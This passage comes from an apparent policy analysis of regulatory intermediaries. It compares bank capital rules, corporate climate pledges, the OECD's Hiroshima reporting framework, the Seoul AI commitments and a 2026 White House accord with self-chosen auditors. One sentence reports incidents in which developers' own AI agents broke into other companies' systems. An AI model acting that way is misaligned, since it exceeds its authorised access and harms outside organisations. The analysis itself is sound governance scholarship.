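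Private intermediaries usually have no legal power to punish, but they can help enforce rules. A certifier can publicise a failure or withdraw the right to use a product label. If customers care about the label, breaking a voluntary standard becomes costly. One organisation may also work at several stages. FLOCERT, which audits producers for Fairtrade International, interprets the Fairtrade standards, advises on how to meet them, resolves labelling disputes and reports back on how the rules work in practice.

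### Chains, tacit intermediaries and overlapping roles

Real regulatory systems rarely have just three actors. A regulator that relies on private auditors, for example, may need someone to check the auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a chain of intermediaries in its voluntary programme for certifying foreign food producers. Under the *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification*, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which may be private organisations or foreign governments. The accreditation bodies assess certification bodies, observe some of their work and report to the FDA. The certification bodies audit food facilities unannounced and must notify the FDA if they find a condition that could cause a serious risk to public health.

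The FDA can remove either kind of body from the programme. Producers have a reason to seek a certificate because it can help an importer qualify for faster entry into the United States, and in some circumstances the FDA can refuse food that arrives without one. The agency completed the rule in November 2015 but did not announce the first recognised accreditation body until January 2018.

*The Taming of the Stew* (Lytton, 2017) concludes from a case study of food safety that additional intermediaries can make the original ones easier to control without being equally hard to control themselves. Someone still has to check the new intermediaries, such as accreditation bodies, but adding them need not just move the problem up a level.

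At the other extreme, a regulator may rely on a third party with which it has no arrangement. Suppose an environmental agency cannot inspect every factory, so it requires all of them to publish their emissions. It expects local campaigners to use the figures to pressure the worst polluters. The campaigners are tacit intermediaries, even if they have never spoken to the agency.

Arrangements like this are informal, but Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019) distinguish two meanings of the word in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*. An intermediary may lack an official mandate, or it may have no written procedure for its work. A campaign group that scores factories by a detailed published method is informal only in that no authority has endorsed it. Brès and colleagues suggest that informal roles may matter even more than formal ones, but they propose this as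 a topic for further research and did not measure it.

An intermediary can also write rules. National food inspectorates in Europe are intermediaries because they explain EU legislation to food businesses and check that they comply. But Havinga and Verbruggen (2015), in *A Critical Look at the Concept of Regulatory Intermediaries in Food Safety*, point out that the inspectorates also set their own detailed requirements when they implement the legislation. Abbott and colleagues would call such an inspectorate a secondary regulator. The more general the original rule, the more its practical meaning depends on whoever fills in the details.

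In self-regulation, the regulator and the target overlap. Under Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, an industry association sets rules for its own members. The association's interests may still differ somewhat from those of any one company, because it acts for the industry as a whole and may develop some autonomy from its members. It can also bring in independent monitors. Abbott and colleagues think that whether such overlaps make regulation worse depends on the formal structure and on the informal relationships between those involved.

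The basic model runs from regulator to target, but information also flows back. A company can complain to the regulator directly or through an intermediary, which may filter the complaint, lend it credibility or add its own demands. Auld and Renckens (2017), in *Rule-Making Feedbacks through Intermediation and Evaluation in Transnational Private Governance*, studied this at the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). Auditors learn how the rules work by applying them to particular fisheries, and may use that knowledge strategically to influence revisions. Requiring auditors to be transparent about their work makes the MSC less dependent on what they choose to tell it. People outside the system also evaluate it, even when they lack information, and press for changes.

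The basic model leaves out the people a rule is meant to protect. In *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes*, Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2017) therefore propose beneficiaries as a fourth category and show that they can also act as intermediaries. For instance, factory workers can ask the Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of trade unions and campaign groups, to take up violations of their labour rights, and the workers themselves supply the evidence.

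Workers seem to notice violations that auditors miss. *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?* (2016) discusses a study by Anner of 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association, a private regulatory body, conducted between 2002 and 2010. Freedom of association, which includes the right to join a union, accounted for only 5% of the violations its auditors detected but a third of the complaints made through its separate complaints procedure. The Worker Rights Consortium, which encourages workers to complain and then investigates, was six times more likely to find such violations. Some of this difference may reflect which factories each organisation visited, since the consortium goes where workers have complained. Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that a factory has few violations of union rights just because an audit found few.

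Beneficiaries may also disagree with the rule that an organisation enforces on their behalf. Rugmark, a scheme against child labour in carpet-making, had no clear process for consulting the children or their parents. Many parents in India's carpet-making areas were sceptical of or opposed to the ban and the inspections, and wanted better schools, food and clothing for their children.

### Four forms of capture

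Capture usually means that an industry dominates the agency that regulates it. Abbott and colleagues define it more broadly, to cover any case where one actor in a regulatory system dominates another and prevents it from doing its job independently. They describe four forms.

**The target captures the regulator.** In this classical form of capture, a regulator makes or applies rules to suit the companies instead of the public. Intermediaries can make this less likely by exposing misconduct by the regulator or the target. They are most likely to do so when they care about the rule's purpose, as beneficiaries often do.

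**The target captures the intermediary.** An auditor might overlook a company's failings or recommend rule changes that the company wants. The risk is greater when the company pays the auditor and can threaten to hire another, a practice known as intermediary shopping. Where certifiers compete for business, a company needs to find only one that is lenient. Accreditation, compulsory rotation of auditors and their concern for their reputations reduce the risk.

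In 2012, a fire broke out in a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had certified shortly beforehand. The case shows how badly certification can fail, but proving capture would require evidence that the factory's influence over the auditors affected their findings, since auditors can also miss a danger through incompetence or haste.

**The intermediary captures the regulator.** Intermediaries often know more than the regulator about how a rule works, so the regulator may come to follow their advice without being able to judge it. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because document checks are cheaper and easier to do consistently. They urge regulators to adopt requirements that an auditor can verify on paper, even though such requirements may reveal less about actual conditions at the sites.

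**The regulator captures the intermediary.** Some control by the regulator is useful because it can stop an intermediary from pursuing other goals or falling under a target's influence. But an intermediary dominated by the regulator may be unable to follow its professional standards and may lose targets' trust. A regulator might also introduce an intermediary mainly to look active or to distract from its own failings.

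An intermediary can make capture by the target more or less likely, depending on how the system works. In a summary of the model for Lodge's collection *Regulation scholarship in crisis?* (2016), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal argue that capture is easier if the target can choose to capture either the regulator or the intermediary, whichever takes less effort, and harder if it must capture both and they watch each other. For example, if a certificate is enough to get a shipment of food into a country, an exporter needs to influence only the certifier. If the food agency also inspects some certified shipments, a lenient certifier protects the exporter less and may be found out. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Enriching the RIT framework*, therefore stress who selects intermediaries and how.

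### Does the definition include too much?

Havinga and Verbruggen objected in 2015 that the label "intermediary" may explain very little if any actor can be one. They were responding to an earlier, very broad description of intermediaries that included vigilant civilians and consumers. After mapping food safety regulation, they asked, "who's not a regulatory intermediary?" A multinational food manufacturer, for example, is a target because it has to obey government rules, an intermediary when it passes those rules on to its suppliers, and a regulator when it imposes its own quality controls on them.

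The objection also applies to the 2017 definition, which still allows any actor to be an intermediary. Abbott and colleagues accept that the roles blur in practice, but argue that distinguishing them still helps in understanding the overall relationships. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, they add that the model is more complicated than the usual principal–agent model but much simpler than the world, and defend it as a baseline for more detailed analysis. Havinga and Verbruggen became more favourable to the model. Their 2017 article, *Understanding complex governance relationships in food safety regulation*, found it useful for breaking a complex system into separate regulatory chains and examining what each actor contributes.

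This reply works if "intermediary" describes what an actor does in relation to a particular rule, because the manufacturer's three roles then belong to different relationships and cause no confusion. The resulting labels can still be surprising, as when *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, a study of the EU's Digital Services Act, treats large online platforms as intermediaries and their users as the targets. Many people would think of the platforms as the regulated companies.

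The reply is less convincing as a defence of the model's power to explain, because identifying an intermediary does not show that it changed anything. The more specific claims that accompany the model can explain more, because evidence could count against them. These include the expectation that broad rules lead to more use of intermediaries, and the warning that auditors are easier to capture when the target pays them.

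Tacit intermediaries are the hardest type to define. Almost anyone who criticises a company could count as one unless there is some sign that the regulator expected them to act, such as a duty on the company to publish information critics could use. Abbott and colleagues do not say what evidence would be enough to show this expectation.

Lytton argues that in complex systems such as food safety, many standards emerge from interactions within a network, so tracing them to one authoritative "rule-maker" is misleading. He prefers the term "regulator", which does not imply that a single body wrote the rule.

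### Three questions for identifying an intermediary

Researchers have begun to use the model for AI, for instance in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on companies that provide computing power, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), on private regulatory services. For any rule, including a voluntary pledge, three questions are enough to assign the basic roles:

1. Who made the rule?
2. Whose conduct must change?
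3. Who else acts on that conduct in conjunction with the rule-maker?

The answer to the first question may include several actors, as Lytton's criticism suggests, and some of them may also appear in the answer to the second. An actor belongs in the answer to the third question only if it has a link to the rule-maker and tries to influence the target. The link may be a contract, a grant of authority, support, or evidence that the rule-maker was relying on the actor to act.

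For certified food imports, the regulator is the FDA, which made the programme's rules. The targets are the foreign food facilities that have to meet safety requirements, and the intermediaries are the accreditation and certification bodies. For Responsible Care, the industry association made the rules and its member companies have to follow them. An independent monitor working with the association would be an intermediary. Without one, the association regulates its members directly, and the companies are both regulator, through their association, and target.

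## Three arrangements where the intermediary is easy to identify

Bank capital standards, company climate pledges and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers all rely on intermediaries that are easy to identify. They are useful comparisons for AI summit pledges because their intermediaries differ greatly in what they can do to a company that falls short.

### Bank capital standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they should have to absorb losses. According to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial supervisor (KNF), the committee's 45 members are central banks or supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. The committee has no power over any bank. Its charter is not a treaty, and *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* adds that it has no legal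 personality. The committee agrees standards and expects national authorities to bring them into law.

For example, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, should equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The European Union put the same figure into a regulation that binds banks directly, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least €4.5 billion of common equity. If it has only €4 billion, its supervisor can order it to raise the missing €500 million or reduce its risks. The supervisor can also stop the bank from paying dividends and, in the worst case, withdraw its licence. The bank deals only with its supervisor throughout this process, not with the committee.

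In this chain the committee is the regulator, the banks are the targets, and the national authorities are the intermediaries. The authorities that write the binding rules are also secondary regulators. Many of the national authorities helped write the original standard as committee members, so they have more reason to apply it than an outside contractor would.

The chain is weakest between the committee and the national authorities. Under the Basel Committee's charter, members commit to apply its standards at home by an agreed date and to have their rules reviewed for consistency with those standards. But the committee cannot force a country to comply if the country legislates late or softens a requirement to help its own banks. The charter also commits members to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests", which implies that the two can differ. Even so, countries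 have widely adopted the standards, including some non-members.

### Company climate pledges at UN conferences

Climate pledges are the closest precedent for AI summit pledges. Companies announce them around meetings of governments, join voluntarily, and largely choose their own targets. Unlike AI summit pledges, climate pledges involve several organisations that act as intermediaries between the governments and the companies.

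Orchestration theorists took an early interest in such arrangements. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *International regulation without international government*, argued that international organisations focused too much on treaties and could achieve more by supporting and steering private schemes. They drew many of their examples from the UN Environment Programme. Hale and Roger (2014), in *Orchestration and transnational climate governance*, compiled a dataset of cross-border climate initiatives, including city networks, voluntary corporate targets and rules for carbon markets, and found that states and intergovernmental organisations had orchestrated nearly a third of them. They also studied two of the most active orchestrators, the World Bank and the United Kingdom. That share covers the years before the 2015 Paris Agreement and does not measure how far the initiatives cut emissions.

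*Ten years of Global Climate Action* (Chan, Glass and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main orchestrators today. They are the UN climate secretariat, the governments that preside over the annual climate conferences, and the High-Level Champions, two envoys whose role governments created when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Under the RIT model's definitions, the intermediaries are the initiatives that recruit companies and the organisations that collect their data. The companies are the targets, but also partly rule-makers, because each decides how much to cut emissions and by when.

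The UN secretariat runs a public register of these pledges, the Non-State Actor Zone for Climate Action (NAZCA), which it launched at the Lima conference in 2014. According to UN Climate Change's *Non-State Actor Zone for Climate Action*, a company registers its pledge indirectly, by joining a recognised initiative or reporting to one of the UN's data partners, which pass the information on. Since November 2021 the register has also tracked progress, in some cases as a percentage. For example, a company that promised to cut its annual emissions from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000 and has reached 80,000 is 40% of the way there. The company may report this percentage, or the data partner may calculate it from the company's figures.

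UN staff screen each new initiative for eligibility, and ask how it monitors progress and whether it has the capacity to do so. The register then carries information from the initiatives and data partners "as-reported", without the secretariat's endorsement.

Checking was limited from the start. Data-Driven Lab (2016) found that only two of the register's seven data providers at the time directly tracked whether their members were carrying out their commitments. In 2022 governments invited the secretariat to use the register to ensure "greater accountability of voluntary initiatives" (C2ES, *Accountability of voluntary initiatives including non-Party stakeholders at COP28 and beyond*, 2023). C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, warned that a lack of money and technical capacity made it hard to collect and verify the data accurately.

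UN Climate Change's *Yearbook of Global Climate Action 2025* (2025) counts more than 43,000 companies, cities and other actors in the register, up from around 18,000 in 2020, and 243 initiatives, up from 149. Only 49 initiatives filed a progress report for 2025, though many others supplied figures for a separate set of indicators. WRI, an environmental research institute, concludes that regular public reporting by climate initiatives remains the exception. Some issue only occasional statements or press releases, and others have no formal process for tracking results.

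The UN Global Compact's *Join the Campaign for Our Only Future* called on companies to set emissions targets in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The Compact is the UN's network for business, and it made the appeal ahead of the 2019 UN Climate Action Summit. The intermediary was the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a private body that sets criteria for corporate climate targets and checks whether proposed targets meet them. Companies that joined had 24 months to submit a target and have it approved. The SBTi later extended the deadline for net-zero targets to 31 January 2024.

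By the end of the campaign, 1,045 companies had joined. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) analysed 971 of them, leaving out companies that had merged or were waiting for sector guidance. It found that 84% had set a target or were having one checked. But on 7 March 2024 the SBTi publicly removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies. The two groups overlap because 60% of those 239 had set a near-term target and failed only on the long-term one, so the 84% figure overstates how many companies did everything they had promised.

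The SBTi's main sanction was removal from its list, and for years few people would have noticed it. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* reports that before February 2023, companies that missed the deadline silently disappeared from the SBTi's public dashboard and left no trace in its downloadable data. An investor could not have told whether such a company had broken a promise or had never made one. The removals in 2024 were public, which at least made the failure visible.

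### How far companies kept their climate pledges

Setting a target on time is a modest test of success. Researchers have also examined whether the initiatives do what they set out to do, whether their members' emissions fall, and whether companies meet their targets. The results differ enough that a single success rate would be misleading.

The longest series of studies measures what initiatives produce. Using a 2015 database, Chan et al. found that most climate actions had performed well in producing outputs a year after launch. But NewClimate Institute (2022) reviewed initiatives from all the major climate summits and campaigns since 2014 and found that their overall productivity was declining. Chan and colleagues' 2025 study of a sample of 387 initiatives found that effectiveness in producing outputs had levelled off since 2018. The underlying data, presented in Global Data Lab's *CoAct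 Database*, show that the number of highly effective initiatives has fallen while more perform at a medium or low level.

These studies score how well an initiative's outputs fit its stated function. An initiative that aims to spread knowledge, for instance, should publish guidelines or hold training events. Scores run from 0 to 1, but Global Data Lab's *Climate Cooperative Initiatives Database* cautions that even a 1 does not ensure that the initiative solves the problem. A group could publish every report it planned while its members' emissions rose. The levelling-off is still concerning, because an initiative that produces little of what it planned is unlikely to have changed its members' behaviour. Chan and colleagues partly blame weak monitoring, opaque governance and a lack of control over membership.

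The most favourable evidence concerns emissions. *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* (Ruiz Manuel and Blok, 2023) examines 102 of the largest members of corporate initiatives, including the SBTi. Between 2015 and 2019, these companies' combined emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought fell by 35.6%, which put them broadly on track for keeping warming below 2°C. However, a small number of companies with very high emissions made most of the cuts. The sample also covers only large companies that publish environmental data, and a fall in emissions after joining does not show that membership caused it. A power company, for example, might have closed its coal plants anyway because gas had become cheaper.

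In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang identified 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 had met their targets and 88 had failed. The researchers could not find an outcome for the other 320, almost a third, so the number of failures could be anywhere from 88 to 408. The sample consists of companies that disclosed targets through CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data, so it is broader than the pledges made around UN conferences.

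Of the 88 companies that failed, Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78, and only 26 companies acknowledged the failure there. None of the 88 issued a press release about it, and the media covered only three of them, all of which had already admitted the failure in their reports. The 88 companies' share prices did not react significantly, and neither media sentiment nor environmental scores worsened significantly. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and environmental rating agencies viewed them favourably. Companies in this sample could therefore benefit from setting a target and lose very little if they missed it.

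This is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on publication, because it assumes that someone will read the information and act on it. For these targets, hardly anyone did. Publicity could still work elsewhere, for example on AI companies, which are fewer and more closely scrutinized than a thousand firms in ordinary industries. But a public register alone is weak grounds for expecting companies to keep a pledge.

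The intermediary may also collapse. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), asked banks to reduce the emissions linked to their loans and investments. It had almost 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), but banks began to leave after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. In August 2025 the alliance asked its remaining members to vote on whether it should stop having members and become a source of guidance. UNEP FI (2025) described this model as the most appropriate way to keep supporting banks. The alliance closed in October.

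Banks can still use the alliance's guidance, but they no longer have a membership to lose. An intermediary that depends on volunteers has little power to discipline them, because the companies it would most need to press can leave. A bank can escape its supervisor only by giving up its licence or moving its business abroad.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers

The third arrangement concerns AI itself. At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began work on common rules for advanced AI. The resulting Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary international code of conduct that lists 11 kinds of action for developers to take, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and marking AI-generated content. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code is a text that governments adopted and then invited companies to follow.

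The G7 also chose an intermediary. It called on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to develop ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a pilot in the summer of 2024, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. In RIT terms, the G7 is the regulator, the OECD is the intermediary, and the AI developers are the targets. The request resembles delegation because it assigned a specific task, but the OECD can only invite companies to take part.

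A company takes part by answering a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes in full under the company's name. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first version. It had 39 questions in seven sections, on:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting on what AI systems can and cannot do
- internal governance and handling of incidents
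- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and risks to society
- benefits to people and the wider world

Companies could choose how long to make their reports and whether to describe particular models or the whole organisation. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Someone comparing how two developers test for dangerous capabilities might therefore find a general policy in one report and a link to a web page in the other.

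The answers were also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues trace some of this vagueness to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. But they also noted that some leading developers, which had the resources to give more detail, pointed readers to their existing publications.

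The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and leaves companies responsible for their accuracy. Organisations that take part are recognised under the Hiroshima Process brand, but the OECD stresses that this recognition does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. The OECD also analyses the reports as a group, describing common practices without ruling on individual companies. A study in September 2025 drew on the first 20 reports, and the next will use those submitted by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

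Participation has grown. On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. The OECD encourages annual updates, and 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again the following year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years, and Cohere joined in 2026. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese company. The framework is open only to organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that have adopted its AI recommendation.

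The total is a poor measure of how well the list covers the most advanced models, because it includes telecommunications companies, consultancies, a Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD has deliberately opened the framework to such organisations. In May 2026 it launched version 2.0, which is simpler for small businesses and also covers AI agents. The new version has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them, or only use them, which should make reports easier to compare within each group.

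The pledges made at the launch can be checked against the list. OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had promised to submit a report under the new version. By the end of November, six months later, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI had promised a report but had never submitted one. Amazon had reported in October 2025 and promised to use the new version, but had no 2026 report. The OECD accepts reports at any time, and the September date mattered only for inclusion in its next review, so nobody had missed a deadline. The OECD also had no penalty to impose on organisations that did not report.

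The OECD could make the reports easier to compare by grading them, but that might drive companies away. Bogen and colleagues cite University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations and found objections to a proposed system for ranking or scoring reports. Bogen and colleagues also expect some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. Yet a company with strong practices gains little from the present system because readers cannot easily tell its report from a weaker one. The OECD thus faces a version of the governor's dilemma, in which more demanding terms would make the reports more useful but could reduce their number.

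As intermediate steps, Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies could state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Governments could take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or award funding. A company that did not report could then miss out on contracts or funding, even though the OECD still could not penalise it.

### Legal power and the power to publish

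| Arrangement | Rule-maker | Intermediary | Target | Strongest response to a laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital standards | Basel Committee | National authorities | Banks | Binding orders, limits on dividends, loss of licence |
| UN climate pledges | Governments set the overall goal, initiatives set criteria, companies choose targets | Initiatives and data partners | Companies | Public removal from a list |
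| Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | OECD | AI developers | None beyond the absence of a published report |

The banking standard is no more binding in international law than the Hiroshima code. It strongly affects banks because national supervisors already had legal authority over them and agreed to use it. The SBTi and the OECD have no such authority. They can publish what companies tell them, and the SBTi can publicise a missed deadline, but any consequences for the company have to come from customers, investors, journalists or governments who respond to the information.

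## Who the intermediary is when governments convene companies directly

The Basel Committee, the UN climate secretariat and the G7 all rely on named organisations to deal with companies for them, but governments that convene AI companies have mostly not named any. An intermediary may still exist, because the regulator–intermediary–target (RIT) model allows intermediaries to work with a regulator indirectly or without a formal arrangement.

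There are five plausible answers. Governments may deal with the companies directly, without an intermediary. The intermediary may be the company itself, an industry body, or the public institutes and private evaluators that test models. Or the usual roles may be reversed, so that companies make the rules and governments endorse them. Abbott and colleagues published their definitions before any of these pledges existed, so all five answers apply their theory rather than report their findings.

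### The Seoul commitments through the five stages

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best test, because no other pledge spells out so much of what a company must do.

Governments and companies both put severe risk on the agenda. Britain organised the Bletchley summit around it, and in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published the kind of document that the pledge would later require. Before Bletchley, the Ditchley Foundation and Berkeley also held a discussion with leading AI researchers and Chinese participants. Such a meeting can influence which problems governments take up, but there was not yet a rule for anyone to pass on to companies.

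Britain and South Korea then agreed a text with sixteen companies. The published version includes no drafting history, so it is hard to know whose wording prevailed. One clue is that all seven companies from the 2023 White House pledge signed again at Seoul, and the list of current best practices largely repeats what they had already promised.

After signing, the company does most of the work. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to break into a power grid's control systems without human help would pose an intolerable risk. To implement the pledge, its staff choose a test for this ability and prepare safeguards, perhaps after consulting the home government. To monitor the risk, they run the test on each new model and may invite an outside evaluator to repeat it. If a model has the ability and no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised to stop. Stopping would be enforcement,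 and the decision belongs to managers who may lose a great deal of money by making it.

The company therefore acts at all five stages. The host governments act mainly at the first two, and outsiders take part in the other three only if the company invites them or publishes something they can use.

### Direct collaboration

Britain and South Korea persuaded the companies directly, an approach known in orchestration theory as collaboration. The Seoul text has no monitor, whereas the G7 asked the OECD to monitor the Hiroshima code. Britain belongs to the G7, so its government already knew of the idea of attaching a monitor to a voluntary text.

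Collaboration accurately describes how the companies came to sign, but it fits the later stages less well. The term suggests that the governor keeps dealing with the target, whereas the text gives the hosts almost no further role. The text also mentions independent evaluators, home governments and the public. It requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, which is some evidence that the governments expected outsiders to read them and react.

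Under orchestration theory, the Seoul pledge has no intermediary, because an orchestrator has to enlist one and Britain and South Korea enlisted nobody through the pledge. The RIT model also recognises tacit intermediaries, which a regulator relies on without engaging them. Under that model, those outsiders count as several weak intermediaries, all active after the signing.

### The company as intermediary

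A developer passes duties on to many other people by making its staff responsible for safety tests, asking suppliers to protect its model weights, and forbidding customers to use its models for crimes. Other companies do similar work for governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the example of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding after certain violations. A developer that closes the account of someone using its model to write malicious software is in a similar position to the airline, with the user as the passenger.

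This would be the right way to see the pledge if governments wanted only to prevent misuse by customers, but the central Seoul promises are about the company's own decisions, such as where to set a threshold and whether to release a model. Some severe risks also involve no malicious customer. In the incidents that preceded the September 2026 accord, for example, the developers' own AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

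A developer does not become an intermediary by instructing its staff either, since its employees are part of the target. Its dealings with customers and suppliers are better seen as a second regulatory relationship, below the government's relationship with the developer. In that second relationship the developer may be an intermediary, or a regulator if it writes the terms of use. These roles don't show who acts on the developer itself. Similarly, an airline that checks passengers carefully may still neglect its aircraft, so someone else has to inspect them.

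### The Frontier Model Forum

The most obvious industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. They had signed the first White House pledge five days earlier. The full text of that pledge committed companies to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which links the Forum to a government-convened rule. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

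The Forum also has expertise and access to its members, two of the capacities that regulators look for in an intermediary. It has used them to do implementation work. In November 2024 it published a brief on what a safety framework should contain, when the Seoul signatories were supposed to be writing theirs. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

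At the time of the Seoul summit, however, the Forum's six members were a minority of the sixteen signatories. Samsung, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai and G42 were not members, and several of the non-members probably needed guidance more than the members did. The Seoul text gives the Forum no task. The Forum also lacks independence from the companies that fund it, which makes it a doubtful monitor, and its main work has been research, guidance and information exchange.

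Responsible Care, the chemical industry programme, is the nearest comparison, but there the industry association made the rules for its members. The Forum did not make the Seoul rule and is best described as a tacit intermediary that helps some signatories implement it.

President Trump seemed to have a stronger form of industry control in mind in September 2026. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." To do that, Meta and OpenAI, for example, would need some way to examine each other's controls. The accord's four steps don't provide one, and each company is responsible for its own controls, auditor and board committee.

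### Public institutes and private evaluators

Evaluators come closest to the usual picture of an intermediary. They test models, have specialist knowledge and may be independent of the developers. Several governments have built public institutes for this work, and the Seoul text mentions external evaluation. Under that text, companies are also to take input from trusted actors when they set thresholds, so evaluators could help with implementation by advising on thresholds, as well as monitoring companies.

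Evaluators' link to the rule-makers is less clear. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government, which co-wrote the Seoul pledge. When the institute tests a model, the regulator is arguably doing its own monitoring, as a food agency does when it sends its own inspectors. A private evaluator is a third party, but the developer decides whether to hire one, which one, and how much to show it. WHO, by contrast, could choose which outbreak-reporting networks to work with, and the health ministries had no say.

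A company's home government could also be an intermediary, because the RIT model allows states to fill that role. The United States signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, so it would have had at least a diplomatic link to the hosts if it had examined OpenAI's thresholds. China did not sign the declaration. If Zhipu.ai consulted the Chinese government about its thresholds, that government would be advising on a pledge it had no part in, perhaps with different aims from those of Britain and South Korea.

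An evaluator becomes an intermediary under the Seoul pledge only when a company gives it access, and even then it is usually closer to the target than to the regulator. Groups that score companies' published frameworks are tacit intermediaries and do not need permission, but they depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Companies as rule-makers

The idea that the roles are reversed starts from the fact that AI companies know more and decide more than the governments that convene them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private companies make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. At Seoul, companies that already had safety frameworks promised to have them, and kept the right to set and revise the thresholds. On this view,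 the governments mainly added prestige.

In orchestration theory, that contribution is called ideational support, the kind WHO gave to outbreak-reporting networks. Here the support would go in the opposite direction. Companies would be the governors, and governments would lend their standing to rules the companies had written.

But an intermediary also has to change someone's conduct, and it is not obvious whose conduct the governments would be changing on the companies' behalf. The best candidate is other companies. A few leading developers had worked out an approach to severe risk, and two governments then persuaded a much larger group, including companies in China and the United Arab Emirates, to promise something similar. On this interpretation, the governments carried a rule from the early adopters to the rest. Supporting it would require evidence that the early adopters were relying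 on governments to do this, and the published text of the pledge contains none.

The reversal also understates what governments did. They chose the occasion, invited the companies, and attached a public deadline to the promise. Chesterman stresses that states retain formidable control over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. A government may leave these powers unused. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so American companies had little reason in September 2026 to expect a federal law soon. This strengthens the companies' position, but the government still has the power to legislate.

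Rule-making at Seoul is better described as having two levels. The governments and companies together made the general rule, and each company then made the detailed rule for itself. In RIT terms, each company is both a target and a secondary regulator. European food inspectorates are also secondary regulators because they set detailed requirements under general EU law, but they set them for other people's businesses.

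### Auditors in the White House accord

The September 2026 accord changed who counts as the intermediary at the monitoring stage. An external auditor hired under the accord is an intermediary under any reading of the RIT definition, because the rule-makers asked for an auditor to check the target's controls.

Trump gave the models' complexity as a reason for not sending in government inspectors. Duball quotes him as saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." A lack of expertise is one of the most common reasons for governing through a third party. A governor that lacks expertise would normally want to choose the expert, or at least decide who is qualified, but under the accord the companies make that choice.

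The reporting line also runs inside the company, so an auditor who finds a serious weakness reports it to the company's own directors. Under the accord's clause on board committees, as published by Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese news service, the committee oversees the auditors and the internal control team and receives their reports. The committee may well be independent of the chief executive, but it is still part of the company and therefore part of the target.

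The US food import programme has accreditation bodies that assess the auditors, a layer that is missing here. Two people in the auditing business have made a similar point about the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from an auditor's point of view, calls for rules for the profession and argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have something to gain, and Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Their argument still matches what Abbott and colleagues expect when targets pay for their own audits and can shop around.

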